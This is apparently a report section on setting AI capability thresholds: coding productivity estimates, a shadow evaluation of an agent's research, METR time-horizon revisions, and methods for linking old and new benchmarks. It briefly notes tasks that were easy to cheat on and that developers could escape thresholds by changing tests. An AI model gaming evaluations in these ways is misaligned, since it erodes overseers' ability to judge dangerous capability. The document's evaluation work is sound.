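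Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to work that people still have to do, such as reviewing code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version with one stage and equal weights shows how strong the limit is. If AI multiplies its side of the work by k and human effort stays the same, output is multiplied by

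$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}k^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{-1/3}$$

Output rises by 24% when k is 2.8 and by 26% when k is infinite. Above 2.8, better coding adds almost nothing unless AI also takes over some of the review.

These estimates are not experimental, and developers may adopt a tool just as they start a busy project, which would inflate the estimated gain. The researchers checked for this by applying the same method to coding tools without AI, and they found no difference in trends before adoption. A randomised trial they cite found that AI agents made experienced developers 19% less productive, so the size of the gain at the coding stage is in dispute. The study also covers little of the software that companies write for their own use. A laboratory's internal research code might never need a public release, so the 30% is a poor estimate of AI's effect on AI research. The steep drop in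 gains between stages is still a reason not to infer a research speed-up from the amount of code AI writes.

### Research projects that failed review

Tests of AI research ability have a similar gap, because in most of them a model has to improve a number that a program can check. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried a different method, which they call shadow evaluation. They gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credits for computing. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

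The agent did all the engineering without human help, but both papers failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent proposed directions close to those the human researchers had taken, but rejected them based on small or artificial datasets. It gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half its model budget. When automated reviewers criticised the design, it mostly added caveats. A second run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's own agent software, had nearly all the same faults.

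The reviewers knew an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. But the automated reviewers had raised many of the same objections and never recommended acceptance, so bias is unlikely to explain the verdicts. Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, and stronger models have appeared since. The verdicts also concern whole projects, and research could speed up even if agents don't take over whole projects.

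METR found that agents scored substantially lower when people judged their work as a whole than when it was scored automatically. A time horizon based on automatic scores is therefore probably longer than one based on work that a colleague would accept.

### Task time in other kinds of work

Time horizons carry over to another field only if the time a task takes people also predicts how hard it is for AI there. METR examined nine existing benchmarks in 2025 and found that this relation was strong in competitive programming but weak in questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Video length is only a rough guide to human time, since viewers can skip ahead. On a test of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job did not predict whether o1 could do it, so some natural measures of difficulty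 fail even within software.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, found a weak relation almost everywhere. Experienced workers gave more than 60,000 ratings of 41 models' answers to text-based tasks from across the American economy. An answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits. Overall, 60% of answers met this standard.

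Making a task ten times longer lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27, compared with 1.08 in METR's data. A model that succeeds on 60% of one-hour tasks would succeed on 53% of ten-hour tasks with the first slope and 34% with the second. In roughly half of the job families, the researchers could not distinguish the slope from zero.

The slope for computer and mathematical jobs was −0.29, so the difference is not just between software and everything else. Mertens and colleagues suggest that METR's tasks are more deterministic, with clearer right answers. They also found that errors in the workers' time estimates could explain the gap only if the typical error were a factor of 5.5.

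The form of the tasks may explain more. Each prompt had to contain all the information needed for the task, and the models had to answer in at most 700 words. Most answers were well under the limit, but a job that takes a person a week usually produces more than 700 words. The long tasks may have left out much of the work that makes them long, such as finding information and correcting earlier mistakes.

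When the slope is this flat, a time horizon exaggerates small improvements. If a model's success rate on tasks of a given length rises from 50% to just under 57%, its horizon grows by a factor of ten with a slope of −0.27, but only by a factor of 1.8 with METR's slope. Between spring 2024 and autumn 2025, the best models' horizon on the workers' tasks doubled every 2.7 months, while their success rate on 90-minute tasks rose only from about 60% to just over 70%.

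METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. Developers therefore can't take a number of hours measured on software tasks and use it as a threshold for fraud or laboratory planning. If task time predicts success poorly in the relevant field, the developer should set the threshold as a success rate on specified tasks.

### Correcting a cheap test with a costly study

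A developer can keep using a cheap proxy test and correct its results with a smaller study of the real task. In an invented example, 1,000 novices write plans for a harmless laboratory task, half with a model and half with only the internet. Experts rate 60% of the model group's plans as workable, compared with 30% of the internet group's, for an apparent uplift of 2. The developer then has 100 people from each group attempt the task in the laboratory, 50 whose plans were rated workable and 50 whose plans were not.

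| | Internet only | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Plans rated workable | 30% | 60% |
| Laboratory successes, workable plans | 35 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| Laboratory successes, other plans | 5 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Corrected success rate | 28% | 34% |

The corrected rate weights the laboratory results by how common each kind of plan was among all 500 people in the group:

$$\text{with the model: } 0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.34$$

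The uplift falls from 2 to 0.34/0.28, or about 1.2, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.8 to 1.8.

This example is designed to violate Prentice's condition. A workable plan leads to success 70% of the time when its writer had only the internet, but 50% of the time when a model helped, perhaps because people who worked out the plan themselves understand it better. If the developer had tested only the internet group in the laboratory and applied its rates to both groups, the estimated uplift would have been 1.6. The developer therefore has to include people who used the model in the costly study, and repeat the study when a new model might change the rates.

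How much the cheap test saves depends on how well it predicts the costly result. If ratings are available for a very large group, and they correlate at r with success in the laboratory, then n randomly chosen laboratory participants are worth about

$$\frac{n}{1-r^2}$$

participants without ratings. At a correlation of 0.48, the groups of 320 needed to detect a doubling in a trial like Hong and colleagues' could shrink to about 250, which is still more than three times the size of theirs. At 0.8, about 115 people in each group would be enough.

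## Keeping a threshold fixed when the tests change

A laboratory study of that size is worth paying for only if the cheap test it corrects stays in use, but AI tests rarely stay the same for long. Their makers fix mistakes, add harder tasks and drop those that every strong model passes. If a developer sets its threshold as a score on one of these tests, each revision changes the level of capability that score represents, even though the models and the danger haven't changed.

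### Three readings of Claude Opus 4.5

METR first put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, using its old suite of 170 tasks. The current suite raised the estimate to 5 hours 20 minutes in January 2026. METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake in March, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary source based on METR's data file as it stood in October, puts the horizon at about 4.9 hours. A regulator with a five-hour threshold would have found the same model below it, then above it, then below it again within three months.

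The mistake was a penalty on steep curves, which made success rates fall too gradually as tasks got longer. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). A 20% cut lowers a reading of 16 hours to 12.8 hours. But the 80% horizons generally rose, so the same correction could move a model further from a threshold set at 50% success and closer to one set at 80%.

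The January change of tasks had less regular effects. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, mostly because the old versions were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares readings on the two suites. For the five 2025 models it compares, the new readings are on average 23% longer, with individual changes from 7% to 55%. Readings for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. No single multiplier therefore fits all the models, though the average change for the 2025 models would turn an eight-hour threshold into 9.8 hours.

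Faulty questions cause a similar problem. Auditors have found some in Epoch AI's mathematics test FrontierMath and in OpenAI's coding test SWE-bench Verified. If 10% of a test's problems reject every correct answer, a model that scores 85% has solved about 94% of the sound ones. Once the testers repair the faulty problems, the model should score about 94% overall. Models that used to score about 77% would then reach an unchanged cut-off of 85%.

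More corrections to time horizons are likely, and they may not all be in the same direction. METR's rough adjustment for noise in human times would lower the strongest models' 50% horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), found that counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise horizons by 28% to 47%, so an eight-hour horizon would become 10.2 to 11.8 hours.

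Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, which seems to favour thresholds based on the pace of progress. But doubling times are less stable when the tasks change. METR's new suite shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

These revisions are all small compared with the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5, which runs from 2.7 to 10.4 hours, and a developer with a wide safety margin might never notice them. They are still worth correcting for. Unlike random errors, which differ from model to model, a revision can shift the estimates for most recent models in the same direction, and that has the same effect as changing the rule.

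### Carrying a cut-off to a new test

The remedy is to run both tests on the same models before dropping the old one. Imagine a developer that adds safeguards at a score of 60% on its old test. It gives six models both tests, with the same software and the same budget, and gets these invented results:

| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 14% |
| B | 40% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 29% |
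| D | 60% | 42% |
| E | 70% | 47% |
| F | 80% | 59% |

Later models will take only the new test, so the developer fits a line that predicts the old score from the new one:

$$\text{old} = 14.2 + 1.13 \times \text{new}$$

By this line, 60% on the old test corresponds to about 40% on the new one. But a model that scores 40% on the new test has only an even chance of reaching 60% on the old one. The six models' old scores typically differ from the line by 2.5 points. Because six models can't determine the line exactly, the typical error in predicting a seventh model's old score is larger, about 2.8 points. If missing a model that the old test would have flagged is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the margin below 60% is 1.67 × 2.8, or 4.7 points. The developer should therefore act at a predicted old score of about 55%, or a new score of about 36%. The usual statistical correction for such a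 small sample lowers the new score to 35%.

For the next few models, the developer runs both tests and publishes both scores. Say the seventh model gets 34% on the new test, just under the cut-off, and 61% on the old one. The line predicted 53% on the old test, so its error is three times the typical one. Until the developer knows why, it should rely on the old test and add safeguards.

The overlap between the old and new tests has to come early, because a test that every strong model passes can no longer be used to link scores to a new one. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated weeks after its release. Work on linking a test to its successor should therefore begin almost as soon as the test comes out.

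Changing one thing at a time also helps. METR introduced new testing software along with the new tasks, but it ran five models on the old tasks with both kinds of software. The new software alone took Claude Opus 4.5 from 289 minutes to 270, and the new tasks then took it to 320. The overall rise of 11% therefore combines a fall of 7% and a rise of 19%, though part of each is noise. With the new software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 122 minutes to 164 on the old tasks, a bigger change than most models in METR's comparison showed between the two suites.

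### Anchors that drift

A scale that combines many tests needs links too, because new tests keep joining it and old ones stop being useful. Zhu (2026) built such a scale in *The Price of Intelligence*, using 4,605 scores for 782 models on 64 benchmarks, to measure how fast AI prices fall after allowing for improvements in the models.

Zhu's fit has two stages. The first uses only ten anchor benchmarks and estimates their difficulties and slopes. The second holds those values fixed and fits everything else around them. To qualify as an anchor, a benchmark needed at least ten scores from models on each side of 1 July 2024, and its scores for later models had to have a standard deviation of at least 10 percentage points. Fixing the anchors prevents a recent benchmark with few scores from distorting the link between old and new models, but it also means that any flaw in the anchors affects the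 whole scale.

Zhu therefore checked the anchors for leaked questions. The best check compares models released before a benchmark's publication with models released after it, but seven of the ten anchors are older than nearly every model in the data, so Zhu grouped models by year of release instead. If a 2024 model and a 2026 model have the same estimated capability, the newer one should not do consistently better on one benchmark. Six of the nine anchors Zhu could check this way showed differences between years. Leaks would produce this pattern, but so might other changes in how developers train models.

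When Zhu refitted the scale without those six anchors, the ranking of 496 models hardly changed (the correlation was 0.998), but the distances between models did. One standard deviation of extra capability went with a price 2.7 times as high on the full scale and 1.6 times as high on the reduced scale. The estimated yearly fall in quality-adjusted prices shrank from 59% to 32%. These figures don't account for uncertainty in the capability estimates. Under the method Zhu chose in advance, the estimated fall shrank from 40% to 29%, a difference that could be due to chance.

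A threshold of "ten points above the best model of 2025" depends on these distances, so changing the anchors could move it a long way. Defining the threshold as "at least as capable as a named model" is much safer because it depends only on the order of the models. The order can still change somewhat, since a rank correlation of 0.998 across 496 models allows a typical shift of about nine places, which could matter among closely matched models near a cut-off. Many thresholds also concern a level that no model has reached yet, so there is no model to name.

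Epoch AI anchors its index to two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, instead of to tests. Models can't leak the way test questions can, but the scale can still drift. If new tests widened the estimated gap between the two models by 5%, their scores would stay the same, but a model at 160 would drop to 158.6.

Zhu's price data also show why an overlap is useful. The first version of the paper found that prices fell 52% a year up to August 2026, when the source of the prices changed. But among the 203 models with prices in both July and August, the median price did not change. The apparent drop in August came from the new source, so Zhu now ends the series in July, which gives the yearly fall of 40%.

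### What schools learned about linking tests

American schools had a larger version of this problem in the 1990s. States and publishers used many different tests, and Congress asked whether one scale could link them all, along with the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test given to samples of pupils. The US National Research Council concluded in *Uncommon Measures* (1999) that this was not feasible, but that a link between two particular tests could work under limited conditions. The reliability of such a link depended on the tests' content, format, margins of error and uses, and on the consequences of the results.

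METR's old and new suites are a fairly good pair by this standard, since both consist mostly of software tasks that a program scores. Even so, METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. The next link will be harder to make because both the content and the format changed. Newsroom America reports that METR's November 2026 update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

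In AI, the biggest obstacle to linking scores from different tests may be that the scores have different consequences. A developer wants a high score on a benchmark it advertises and a low score on a test that triggers restrictions. A link fitted before the second test had any consequences may fail once restrictions depend on the result.

The National Center for Education Statistics, a federal agency, has the more modest task of mapping each state's passing standard onto the national scale. If 70% of the pupils in a sample of schools meet the state's standard, the agency finds the national score that 70% of those schools' pupils reach and treats it as equivalent to the standard. The results showed that states' standards for "proficient" differed widely. The agency has repeated the mapping over the years and checks how well each mapped score reproduces individual schools' pass rates.

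This method locates a standard, but it can't show whether a particular pupil who passed one test would pass the other. Applying a capability threshold means judging one particular model, and the developer has perhaps a dozen models while the agency has thousands of pupils. The check on individual schools is still worth copying. A developer could fit the link without one company's models and see how well it predicts their results. If it predicts them badly, those models need their own link or a wider margin.

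### Who should hold the anchors, and for how long

A developer should not hold the anchors for its own threshold, because it might train on them, even by accident, and it gains from any revision that makes the threshold harder to reach. In Zhu's data, developers reported 40% of the scores on the anchor benchmarks, which are the most important part of the scale, compared with 19% on the others.

An independent evaluator or a government institute would be a better choice, but it would need access to old models as well as secret tasks. METR produced new estimates for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured on the old suite, partly because some were no longer available. It ran an early GPT-4 and o1-preview on the new tasks just before OpenAI withdrew the models. Regulators could require developers to keep a few reference models, and the software that ran them, available to the evaluator so that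 it can run each new test on them as it appears.

US agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified process for testing frontier models, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*. Developers would find it hard to train on classified tasks, but if the links between test versions are classified too, outsiders can't tell whether a change repaired the test or relaxed the threshold. The evaluator could keep the tasks secret and still publish the reference models' scores on both versions, the fitted line and its error. METR already does part of this by showing the old suite's readings alongside the current ones on its page and listing its corrections by date.

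Any conversion should expire when either test, its marking or its software changes, or when a new model outperforms the models used to link the tests by more than the margin over which past predictions have been accurate. It should also expire after a fixed time, and six months is a sensible limit for software tasks. On METR's current suite, horizons have doubled every 89 days since 2024, so after six months the conversion would be applied to models with horizons about four times as long. Cybersecurity may need a shorter limit. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that the company's AI agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, though Armadin sells AI-driven attack testing and so has an interest in that claim.

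The threshold has to stay in force when a conversion expires. Otherwise, a developer close to the limit could escape it by waiting or changing the test. Until there is a new conversion, the developer should keep running the old test and follow the stricter reading. If the old test is saturated, the developer should treat a new model as past the threshold unless it has direct evidence to the contrary.

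Where possible, each new test should also be linked to the original reference models, not only to the previous test. If four successive links each raised the cut-off by 5%, a threshold of eight hours would become 9.7 hours.
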